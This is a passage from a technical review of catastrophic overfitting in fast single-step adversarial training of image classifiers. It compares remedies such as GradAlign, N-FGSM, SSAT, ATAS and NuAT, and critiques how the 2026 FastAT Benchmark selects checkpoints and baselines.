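GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget and came within about 2.5 points of PGD-10 training at 8/255 and 4.4 points at 16/255. It also prevented the collapse of PGD-2 at 16/255, but did not help at 8/255, where PGD-2 did not collapse. Training remained stable even at 24/255 and 32/255, but robust accuracy was only 17.07% and 12.93%, not far above the 10% a network would get by always predicting the same class.

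AutoAttack confirmed that GradAlign's robustness was mostly real, but narrowed its advantage over FGSM-RS at 8/255 to less than two points (44.54% against 42.80%). At 16/255, GradAlign scored 20.56% under AutoAttack.

On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign reached 42.08% accuracy under PGD-50, while FGSM-RS collapsed. But training with PGD-2 reached 47.28% and with PGD-10 52.08%, so keeping the loss nearly linear did not make single-step training as robust as multi-step training.

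Other penalties on the gradient also prevented the collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One penalized the gradient's length, and another, called CURE, penalized the difference between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM example. At 16/255 they did worse than GradAlign, with average robust accuracies of 13.64% and 25.38%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that GradAlign does better because it constrains only the gradient's direction.

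### What the penalty costs

GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower. Its penalty depends on the gradient with respect to the image, so reducing the penalty requires the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights. Computing this derivative requires a backward pass through an earlier backward pass, which is called double backpropagation.

GradAlign roughly triples the two passes of FGSM training to the equivalent of six per update, compared with 11 for PGD-10. Niu and colleagues give a higher figure of about eight times the computation of ordinary training, compared with two times for FGSM and 11 for PGD-10. GradAlign therefore loses much of the speed advantage that made single-step training attractive.

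PGD-2 training needs only three passes per update and was slightly more robust than GradAlign at 8/255, so GradAlign is hard to justify there. It is more useful at perturbation sizes where PGD-2 is unreliable. Researchers soon looked for substitutes for GradAlign that needed less compute.

The weight λ also needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. They chose these values by their results on test images, which may make the reported accuracies slightly too high. The exact value was not critical at 16/255, where anything from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. They also trained for up to 200 epochs at 8/255 without a collapse.

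De Jorge and colleagues used a different long schedule and found that the default weight of 0.2 did not prevent the collapse at 8/255, so they had to raise it to 0.632. They also needed larger weights for a wider network on CIFAR-100, and found no competitive setting for that network on SVHN at budgets of 6/255 and above. Some of those runs ended with the network assigning nearly every image to one class. Each failed setting requires another training run, which can cancel the time saved.

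### Is lost linearity the cause?

GradAlign gives better evidence about the cause than the training curves do, because it changes alignment directly and the collapse disappears. This shows that high alignment can be enough to prevent the collapse, but not that low alignment always leads to one.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 16/255 and found that robustness kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. Robustness declined later, then recovered even though alignment was still almost zero. When they added GradAlign, robustness did not decline at all. They concluded that high local linearity is probably sufficient to avoid the collapse but not necessary.

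Their network was much less accurate than the usual ones, and they tested it only with PGD-10 on 1,000 images, so the result is weak evidence about large networks. But small size alone can't explain the result, since the network with four filters was even smaller and lost its alignment and robustness together.

### Mixed results on ImageNet

The ImageNet results also don't fit the simple account well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a 50-layer network with the recipe of Wong and colleagues, once for each setting. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

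| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 42.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 |
| FGSM-RS | 41.1 | 27.8 | 0.1 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 41.4 | 30.5 | 20.3 |

Plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 and 4/255, the budgets in the earlier ImageNet experiments, and was more robust than FGSM-RS at both. Wong and colleagues did not test plain FGSM on ImageNet, so the random start may have contributed little to their good results there.

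At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM did not collapse. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was the reverse, as Lemma 1 would suggest, because FGSM-RS makes shorter perturbations. Alignment still fell together with robustness in the run that collapsed.

De Jorge and colleagues later got the opposite result at 6/255, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% for FGSM-RS. They left out the smaller images that the original recipe uses early in training. Which method fails near this budget may therefore depend on the recipe or the random seed, and neither group reported repeated runs.

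### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

GradAlign also helped to separate this collapse from robust overfitting, the gradual decline in test robustness that Rice and colleagues had found in long runs. GradAlign runs longer than 30 epochs did not collapse, but their test robustness still fell slightly, which suggests that the two problems have different causes. The decline was much larger on the long schedule that de Jorge and colleagues used, where GradAlign with the higher weight peaked at 47.86% test robustness and ended at 36.17%. Adding noise before the FGSM step led to almost the same decline, from 48.48% to 36.56%.

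*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that the two problems may still share a mechanism. During robust overfitting, a network gradually loses features that help it recognize several classes at once, and after a catastrophic collapse it has almost completely lost them. This comparison doesn't show whether losing those features causes the collapse or results from it.

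Niu and colleagues compared ways of altering the training images and found that robust overfitting and the collapse respond to different remedies. Blanking out part of an image, blending two images, and pasting part of one into another all reduced robust overfitting. None of these methods prevented the collapse in FGSM training at 16/255, and all ended with 0.00% robust accuracy. Random noise prevented the collapse and gave 29.40% robust accuracy, but did little against robust overfitting.

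## 2021–2026: cheaper ways to prevent the collapse

GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but it made single-step training about three times slower and needed a lot of memory. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that GradAlign training of a 50-layer ImageNet network did not fit on the V100 GPUs used. Researchers therefore looked for remedies that stay close to FGSM's two passes per update. Most of these change the attack's starting point or its step size. Others add a penalty that takes less computation than GradAlign's, or take extra attack steps only when they seem necessary.

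### More noise and no clipping

One of the cheapest remedies is to add more noise before the attack step. The method of de Jorge and colleagues, N-FGSM, does the following for each batch:

```
1  η ← random noise, uniform between −k and k for each pixel value
2  δ ← η + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + η), y))
3  θ ← θ − τ · ∇_θ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)
```

By default, N-FGSM sets the noise limit k to 2ε, twice the limit in FGSM-RS, and the step size α to ε. It also skips the final clipping. It needs two passes per update and no extra memory.

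If a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, noise of 11 raises the pixel to 111. If the gradient at the noisy image is positive for this pixel, the attack step then adds 8, raising it to 119. The total change is 19, more than twice the budget, and the largest possible change is 24. With the default settings, about half of all pixels change by more than the budget.

Clipping would move this pixel back to 108. It would also move the pixel to 108 if only the noise had been added, so the attack step would change nothing. If the gradient had been negative, the pixel would have ended at 103, which is 5 away from 108 instead of 8. Averaged over all values of the noise, clipping halves the attack's contribution, from 8/255 to 4/255. De Jorge and colleagues measured this weakening in training and found that both it and the loss of robustness grew with the noise.

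The N-FGSM paper argues that the noise can exceed the budget ε because it is not part of the attack. It treats the noise as data augmentation, like the random flips and shifts that training programs already apply. The noisy image becomes a new training image, and the attack stays within ε of it. Noise also reduced clean accuracy much less than an adversarial change of similar size. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM reached 80.58% clean accuracy, compared with 81.90% for GradAlign.

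To check whether larger perturbations give N-FGSM an unfair advantage over methods that stay within the budget, de Jorge and colleagues trained the other methods with a budget of 12/255 and tested them at 8/255. FGSM-RS collapsed. GradAlign's robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.60%, but its clean accuracy fell to 73.29%. Larger perturbations alone don't explain why N-FGSM is stable.

They also varied the noise and the step size separately. The figures are percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 with ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

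| Noise limit k | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 44.14 | 47.93 | 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 44.44 | 48.16 | 49.68 |
| 16/255 | 44.44 | 48.12 | 49.77 |

With the usual step of 8/255, the amount of noise made almost no difference. A longer step gave more robustness but needed more noise to stay stable. With noise of up to 8/255, a step of 12/255 caused a collapse. The longer step also lowered clean accuracy, from 80.58% to 76.49% with the default noise, so de Jorge and colleagues kept the step at ε. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results as uniform noise.

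The wide noise matters more at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255, N-FGSM reached 27.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.64% for GradAlign and 32.22% for PGD-10 training. At 8/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign were level. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM was slightly ahead of GradAlign at both budgets, with 44.36% against 44.11% at 8/255 and 19.00% against 18.40% at 16/255. N-FGSM matched GradAlign with about a third of the computation, but it was still less robust than multi-step training.

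The default settings worked in most experiments. On SVHN at 12/255, the noise had to be 3ε. A wide network needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a shorter step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

### Testing points along the attack direction

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attributed the collapse to the fixed length of the attack. A collapsed network often classifies both the clean image and the full-length FGSM image correctly but misclassifies images in between. The researchers measured how often this happens by testing 100 points along each attack direction. In one run of FGSM-RS, in-between errors appeared at epoch 22, just as robustness fell. These errors were absent between epochs 45 and 72, while the network was robust again, and then returned for good.

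Their method, which later papers call SSAT, looks for these errors during training:

1. Compute the FGSM-RS perturbation δ.
2. Run the network on x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the first of these images that the network misclassifies, or on x + δ if it gets all of them right.

If the network already misclassifies the noisy starting image, the method trains on the unaltered image. With c = 3, it tests points at one third, two thirds and the full length of the perturbation.

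These tests need only forward passes. If a forward pass takes as much computation as a backward pass, SSAT with c = 3 uses the equivalent of 3.5 forward-backward passes per update, compared with two for FGSM-RS and three for PGD-2. In practice, SSAT was faster than PGD-2, taking 3.9 hours instead of 4.5 to train for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

After this long run, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0% for FGSM-RS, 32.3% for SSAT, 34.8% for PGD-2 training and 39.4% for PGD-7 training. SSAT had the highest clean accuracy, at 87.7%.

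Choosing a perturbation size for each image seems to matter, since training still collapsed when Kim and colleagues gave every image the average size that SSAT had used in the same epoch. But SSAT often trains on weak attacks, because it stops at the first error instead of looking for the highest loss. This would explain its high clean accuracy and modest robustness.

Other groups found that SSAT also fails in harder settings. Even after tuning it, De Jorge and colleagues measured 33.01% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 1.88% at 16/255. Huang and colleagues measured 1.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues also tried multiplying the FGSM-RS perturbation by random numbers between 0 and 1, which needs no tests. This prevented the collapse at every budget and gave better robustness than SSAT on all three datasets they tried.

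### Shorter steps for sensitive images

SSAT runs extra tests to choose each image's step size. Huang and colleagues instead used the length of the image's loss gradient, which the attack already computes. They suspected that images with long gradients cause the collapse, because a small change to such an image alters the loss a lot.

To test this, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average gradient length and trained new networks on different parts of the ranking. With a step of 10/255, no network collapsed. As they lengthened the step, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapsed first.

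Their method, ATAS, keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient length and sets the step from it:

v ← β · v + (1 − β) · ‖∇ₓ ℓ‖₂²

α = γ / (c + √v)

With the CIFAR-10 settings, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with a gradient near zero gets a step of almost 16/255. The step falls to 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and to 4/255 when √v is 0.03.

ATAS starts each attack from the perturbation stored in the previous epoch, a technique from ATTA (2019), because a short step from random noise would rarely reach the edge of the budget. This needs no extra passes, but it does need memory. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues shrank each stored perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it again before use, which reduced storage 49-fold, from nearly 800 GB to about 16 GB at standard precision.

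They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer network and a wide 28-layer one. Accuracies are in percent under AutoAttack.

| Training | 18-layer | Hours | Wide | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 42.95 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.67 |
| GradAlign | 43.44 | 0.57 | 39.44 | 3.82 |
| SSAT | 37.06 | 0.61 | 38.82 | 3.53 |
| ATTA | 42.51 | 0.30 | 46.84 | 1.70 |
| ATAS | 45.38 | 0.30 | 48.72 | 1.63 |
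| PGD-10 | 45.97 | 1.23 | 51.27 | 8.49 |

On the smaller network, ATAS came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training in a quarter of the time. ATTA differs from ATAS only in using a fixed step size, so the adaptive step size added two to three points here. On ImageNet at 2/255, the adaptive step size added about one point for a 50-layer network (46.01% against 45.00%). ATTA did not collapse in these tests, so the stored perturbations may account for much of the stability.

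Huang and colleagues also proved bounds on convergence speed, but only for a much simpler problem in which the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the image. The bounds are better for the adaptive step only if gradient lengths vary enough between images.

### Ignoring small gradient entries

ATAS shortens the step for a whole image, while *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) leaves individual pixels with near-zero gradients out of the attack. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a change from 0.0001 to −0.0001 reverses the pixel's whole step. Entries this small give little information about how to raise the loss, but they can make the attack change abruptly from one update to the next.

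ZeroGrad starts from uniform noise, computes the gradient and sets its smallest entries to zero, up to a fraction q of each image's pixel values. It then takes a step of 2ε and clips the result. This step pushes every pixel value whose gradient wasn't set to zero to the limit, whatever its initial noise, while the others keep only their noise. With q = 0.35 and a budget of 8/255, 65% of pixel values change by 8/255 and the rest by 4/255 on average, for an overall average of 6.6/255. Golgooni and colleagues measured 6.5/255 early in training.

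With the same step of 2ε, FGSM-RS had collapsed to 0% robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Leaving out the least informative third of the pixels was therefore enough to prevent the collapse at this step size. The smaller average perturbation doesn't explain the result, because FGSM-RS with a shorter step had an even smaller average perturbation (6.0/255) and reached only 45.44% robust accuracy, compared with 47.55% for ZeroGrad.

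A small gradient entry can still have a reliable sign, so Golgooni and colleagues also proposed MultiGrad, which computes the gradient at three random starting points and changes only the pixels whose gradient sign is the same at all three. This takes four passes per update, though the three gradients can be computed in parallel on separate GPUs. On a single T4 GPU, 30 epochs took 22.5 minutes with FGSM-RS, 22.6 with ZeroGrad, 43.9 with MultiGrad and 87.9 with GradAlign.

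On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, ZeroGrad, MultiGrad and GradAlign all scored between 47.5% and 47.9% under PGD-50. ZeroGrad's main weakness is that q depends on the dataset, with 0.35 needed on CIFAR-10, 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN, where much of each photograph is background. Even then, its accuracy on SVHN under AutoAttack was 30.07%, compared with 38.20% for MultiGrad. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues found no collapse with ZeroGrad but measured only 13.06% robust accuracy, less than half that of N-FGSM.

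If a run collapses, the program can return to a checkpoint from just before the collapse, raise q and continue. Golgooni and colleagues completed 100 epochs this way, starting with q = 0.25 and ending with 0.45. But the program must keep testing the model with a stronger attack to detect a collapse.

### A step size from the update's own gradient

SORA, the 2026 method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the loss gradient at the noisy starting image and p its signs. Moving along p raises the loss at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. At the attacked image the gradient is g′, and the rate has changed to p · g′. SORA computes the ratio of the two rates:

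v = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

If the loss is linear, v is 1. If it curves downward like a parabola, the rate falls steadily and reaches zero at the peak. After a step of size α has reduced the rate to a fraction v, the peak lies at a distance of α/(1 − v) from the start. SORA replaces the α in this expression with a constant α₀ and sets a maximum:

α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

If v is 1 or more, α* is α_max. All the experiments used an α₀ of 0.02, or 5.1/255, and an α_max of 2ε. With v = 0.5, the rule gives a step of 10.2/255. With v = 0, the loss has already stopped rising at the attacked image, and the step shrinks to 5.1/255.

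Neither gradient needs an extra pass. The attack already computes g, and the backward pass for the weight update also gives g′ if it continues one layer further, to the image, much as in free training in 2019. But g′ is available too late to use on the current batch, so SORA uses a moving average of v from earlier batches. This assumes that the network changes slowly and that a collapse affects all images at once.

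Each pixel then gets its own random step between 0 and α*. Teymourian and colleagues added this randomness because a network trained on perturbations of one fixed size can learn to resist only that size. Like N-FGSM, SORA does not clip the result to the budget, so a pixel can change by up to 3ε.

On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest step for nearly the whole run, which suggests that the loss was already close to linear. The adaptive rule was more active on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue. With the same network and a budget of 8/255, accuracies in percent were:

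| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Noise alone was not enough on PathMNIST, although N-FGSM had worked at every budget on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues used one published configuration for each rival method, which could have put the rivals at a disadvantage. They then searched for better settings but found none that worked on PathMNIST without greatly reducing accuracy on other datasets.

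They also removed parts of SORA one at a time on PathMNIST. The full method scored 45.56% under PGD-10. Without adapting the step to the curvature, the score fell to 17.23%. Limiting the step size lowered it to 34.08%, but removing the random steps for each pixel made almost no difference (45.35%).

### Starting from old perturbations

In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also used stored perturbations to prevent the collapse. They noticed that the training attack stopped fooling the network when robustness disappeared, at epoch 20 with FGSM and epoch 74 with FGSM-RS. PGD-2 training did not collapse during the run. Since PGD-2 amounts to FGSM started from an adversarial point, they looked for a way to get such a starting point without an extra pass.

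Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions. FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images. FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch. FGSM-MEP also keeps a running total m of each image's past gradient signs:

s ← sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + η), y))

m ← μ · m + s

δ ← clip(η + α · s, −ε, ε)

η ← clip(η + α · sign(m), −ε, ε)

The network trains on δ, while η becomes the starting point for the next epoch. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients lose influence. If a pixel's gradient has mostly been positive, its value in η keeps increasing even if the latest gradient was negative.

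Jia and colleagues also added a penalty for changing the output between the starting point and the finished attack:

λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖₂²

Here η is the starting point of the current attack. The penalty discourages sharp changes in the network's output along the attack's path, which should keep a single step useful. The attack already computes the network's output at x + η, but backpropagating through that output during training requires extra computation.

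FGSM-BP stores only one batch of perturbations. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, FGSM-EP stores about 154 million numbers, or 0.6 GB at standard precision, and FGSM-MEP stores twice as many. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), which builds on the same three starting perturbations, also describes the methods as needing extra memory rather than extra gradient calculations.

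On CIFAR-10, the three versions each took 73 minutes, and none collapsed. Their best accuracies under AutoAttack were 47.47% (BP), 47.94% (EP) and 49.00% (MEP). Using an image's own past perturbations instead of those from other images therefore added at most 1.5 points.

Wong and colleagues had already tried starting from the previous batch's perturbation and measured 42.37% accuracy under PGD-50. FGSM-BP reached 53.2% under a similar attack. The two methods start from much the same point, so most of the improvement probably came from FGSM-BP's penalty and longer training schedule.

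A stored perturbation may also give the network a clue to the correct label, because earlier attacks used that label to compute it. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar problem, label leaking, in 2016. LIET, a method from 2025, therefore removes label information from the starting perturbation.

### Penalties without double backpropagation

A penalty that contains only outputs or losses, and no gradients, avoids the double backpropagation that makes GradAlign slow.

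NuAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares the network's outputs on a whole batch of clean images X with those on the attacked images X + Δ:

λ · ‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖_*

The difference is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the outputs change in each independent direction. If an attack changes the first output by 1 for each of two images, the norm is √2, or about 1.4. If it changes the first output by 1 for one image and the second output by 1 for the other, the norm is 2. The penalty is therefore larger when the attack changes the outputs for different images in different directions. NuAT also uses this term to strengthen the attack. Computing the outputs on clean images adds about one pass per update.

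At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues measured 50.10% robust accuracy for NuAT, close to PGD-10 training's 51.33%, but its clean accuracy was 7.5 points lower. NuAT still collapsed at larger perturbation budgets, with 3.29% robust accuracy at 16/255. Adding N-FGSM's noise prevented the collapse and raised robust accuracy to 51.12% at 8/255 and 29.19% at 16/255. The combination was also more robust than training with the noise but without NuAT's penalty.

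*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) introduces AAER, which applies a penalty only to abnormal examples, those whose loss the attack step lowers instead of raising. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted, and they become much more common during it. The penalty grows with their number and with how much the attack step changes the network's outputs on them.

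The program already computes the outputs before and after the attack step, so it can find abnormal examples without another attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the extra computation as negligible.

But abnormal examples may appear too late to be a good warning. When Teymourian and colleagues tracked several signals through a collapse, the share of abnormal examples rose only after gradient alignment had begun to fall. In their tests, AAER did better than N-FGSM on ImageNet-100, with 17.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, but scored only 1.89% on PathMNIST.

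ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests directly whether the loss is linear. It picks two random points a and b within the budget around an image, and a third point on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at the third point would be the matching weighted average of the values at the ends. The penalty is the squared difference:

λ · [ ℓ((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t) · ℓ(a) − t · ℓ(b) ]²

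Here t is a random number between 0 and 1, and each ℓ is the loss at that point. For example, if the loss is 1.0 at one end, 2.0 at the other and 2.4 halfway between them, the gap is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 and its square is 0.81.

Ordinary backpropagation is enough to reduce this penalty, but the program has to process three more points per image. If each point took a full pass, an update would take five passes instead of two. ELLE stayed robust on PathMNIST, but Teymourian and colleagues note that it needed considerably more computation or memory than the most efficient methods.

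### Extra attack steps only when needed

Training can also use a short attack by default and lengthen it when there are signs of collapse. Li and colleagues did this in 2020 by switching to PGD whenever robust accuracy dropped. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) instead uses the shape of the perturbation as the warning sign.

The Frank–Wolfe attack replaces PGD's steps with averages:

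δ ← (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ), y))

The weight γ is between 0 and 1, so each step moves δ part of the way towards the corner of the budget determined by the current gradient. A weighted average of two points in the budget is also in the budget, so δ never needs clipping.

The final perturbation, δ, is a weighted average of the sign patterns from all the steps. If the gradient's signs are the same at every step, every pixel value changes by the full limit, ε, and δ has its maximum Euclidean length, ε√d for an image with d pixel values. If signs change between steps, they partly cancel and δ is shorter. The method's distortion measure is the length of δ divided by this maximum. For example, if an attack gives equal weight to two sign patterns that disagree on 30% of pixels, δ is zero at those pixels and the distortion is √0.7, or about 0.84.

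Low distortion means that the gradient changed direction during the attack, which is when a single step becomes unreliable. Wong and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when PGD attacks on a collapsed network left many pixels short of the limit. The adaptive method adds attack steps when distortion falls and removes them when it is high. Measuring distortion requires at least two steps, because a one-step attack has only one sign pattern and can't reveal disagreement between steps.

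## April 2026: 21 methods compared under equal conditions

Each new fast method was evaluated with its own network, training schedule and test attacks, so the published scores are hard to compare. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) compared more than ten methods for robustness and training compute. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark, a larger comparison of 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in a single codebase.

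The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Every method trains an 18-layer network for 100 epochs with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, and without extra or synthetic images. The perturbation budget is 8/255. After each epoch, the program runs PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), and it keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest score. Pan and Yao ran every method with three random seeds.

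They also describe two additions that apply to all methods. One is label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label somewhat less than full probability. The other is weight averaging, which keeps a second copy w̄ of the weights w and changes it slightly after every update:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The copy is roughly an average over the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. It takes almost no extra computation and usually raises robust accuracy.

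The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in percent for some of the methods, with training times for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 | 7,027 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 6,954 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 2,937 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 2,605 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 2,647 | 26.29 | 19.55 |
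| GradAlign | 47.99 | 5,612 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 1,941 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| SSAT | 38.33 | 2,121 | 18.83 | 11.94 |
| FGSM | 37.28 | 1,996 | 16.62 | 14.87 |

On CIFAR-10, NuAT and LIET came within half a point of PGD training with averaged weights and took about 40% of the time. N-FGSM took 28% of the time and scored 2.7 points lower. GradAlign was hardly more robust than N-FGSM and took nearly three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training (28,573 seconds).

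LIET stayed close to PGD training on all three datasets, while NuAT failed on the two harder ones, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT's failure on Tiny-ImageNet may come from its settings. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* (2025), the paper that introduced LIET, used nearly the same training recipe and measured 19.55% for NuAT on Tiny-ImageNet, though NuAT still failed on CIFAR-100 (13.77%). Pan later tried a similar penalty in another method, which failed on both datasets at the penalty weight that suited CIFAR-10 but worked at a quarter of that weight.

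A shared recipe can therefore still favour some methods. Pan and Yao also co-invented LIET, and the benchmark uses the schedule and averaging rate they had used to develop it. LIET's lead over the other fast methods is small enough that better tuning of one of them might reverse it.

### Which PGD baseline?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Whether this is true depends mostly on which PGD result is the baseline. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods scored above PGD without averaging (44.33%), one of them by only 0.01 points, but none scored above PGD with averaging (50.49%).

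The fast methods seem to have used averaging too. The paper says that every method did, which can't be literally true, since it lists PGD training with and without averaging. Plain PGD training used 1.30 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, while the averaged version and the simplest single-step methods all used 1.39 GB. The difference was also 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, where the images are larger. An extra copy of the weights would explain this, because its size doesn't depend on the images. Plain PGD training was therefore probably the only method without averaging, so the averaged version is the fair baseline.

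The plain PGD score is also unusually low. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* reports 48.68% without averaging and 50.26% with it, so averaging added only 1.6 points there, compared with 6.2 in the benchmark. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) also reports 48.68% for PGD training of an 18-layer network, though with a different recipe. If plain PGD training had reached 48.68% in the benchmark, only seven fast methods would have beaten it.

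The best fast methods roughly match averaged PGD training but don't clearly surpass it. LIET led by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, with standard deviations of 0.09 for LIET and 0.16 for PGD, but trailed by 0.26 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.50 on CIFAR-10. A method that Pan published in November 2026 surpassed averaged PGD training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Pan and Yao don't state how many attack steps their PGD training used. In the 2025 LIET paper, PGD training took 5.5 times as much computation as FGSM-RS, which implies ten steps. It took 4.8 times as long to run, compared with 3.7 times in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Interpolating between the 2025 times gives a ratio of about 3.5 for seven steps, so Pan and Yao may have used seven, although different hardware could also explain their lower ratio. The number of steps probably made little difference to robustness, since averaged PGD training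 scored almost the same in both papers.

Training every method for the same number of epochs also favours the fast methods when the aim is to save time. In the 2,605 seconds that LIET needs, PGD training could run for about 37 epochs, and Wong and colleagues had shown in 2020 that PGD training can work well on a much shorter schedule. The benchmark includes neither a shortened PGD run nor PGD-2, so it doesn't show which method gives the most robustness for a fixed amount of computation.

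### How checkpoint selection hides a collapse

Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% in the benchmark, although it normally collapses to zero at this budget. It almost certainly collapsed here too, because when Pan retrained it under the same protocol, robustness disappeared between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. The benchmark's score comes from weights saved before the collapse. Those weights classified only 69.17% of clean images correctly, much like the FGSM networks that Wong and colleagues saved by stopping early.

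Weight averaging also helps these runs. In Pan's run the collapse took about 75 updates. New weights make up less than 4% of the average after 75 updates and about 17% after a full epoch. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's released records. In seven of them the averaged weights never collapsed, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary weights.

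Keeping a saved copy is a reasonable way to get a usable network, but the resulting score doesn't show whether the method is stable. A score for the last epoch, without averaging, would show that.

Selecting networks by their PGD-10 accuracy can also pick a collapsed one, because PGD-10 is not always strong enough to expose the collapse. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting*, the chosen FGSM network scored 90.98% on clean images, 38.66% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The benchmark's FGSM network scored only about four points higher under PGD-10 (42.99%), but 37 points higher under AutoAttack.

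Pan found similar errors while testing variants of the November 2026 method. One selected network scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Comparing the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack could have revealed this failure, because they were almost perpendicular. In another run, the two directions still agreed and validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2%, but the network scored only 25.6% on test images under PGD-50. Pan knew of no test on the validation images that would have revealed this second failure.

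### What three runs reveal

The spread between seeds can reveal failures that an average hides. ELLE, which penalizes departures from a linear loss, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across three runs. If two of the runs had equal scores, they scored about 47% and the third about 3%. Under PGD-10, the same calculation gives about 47% for the failed run and 53% for the other two, so the selection test could easily have missed the failure.

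FGSM-RS varied less, averaging 43.09 ± 5.33%. That would fit two runs at about 46% and a third at about 37%, which is roughly what plain FGSM scored. The third run may have collapsed early, so that its best checkpoint came from before the collapse. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM's noise combined with the AAER penalty averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so this average also mixes failed and successful runs.

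A large spread between runs is stronger evidence of instability than a small spread is of stability. A method that collapses in half of all runs would still get through three runs without a collapse one time in eight. At 95% confidence, three successful runs rule out only collapse rates above about 63%.

### PGD tests change the ranking

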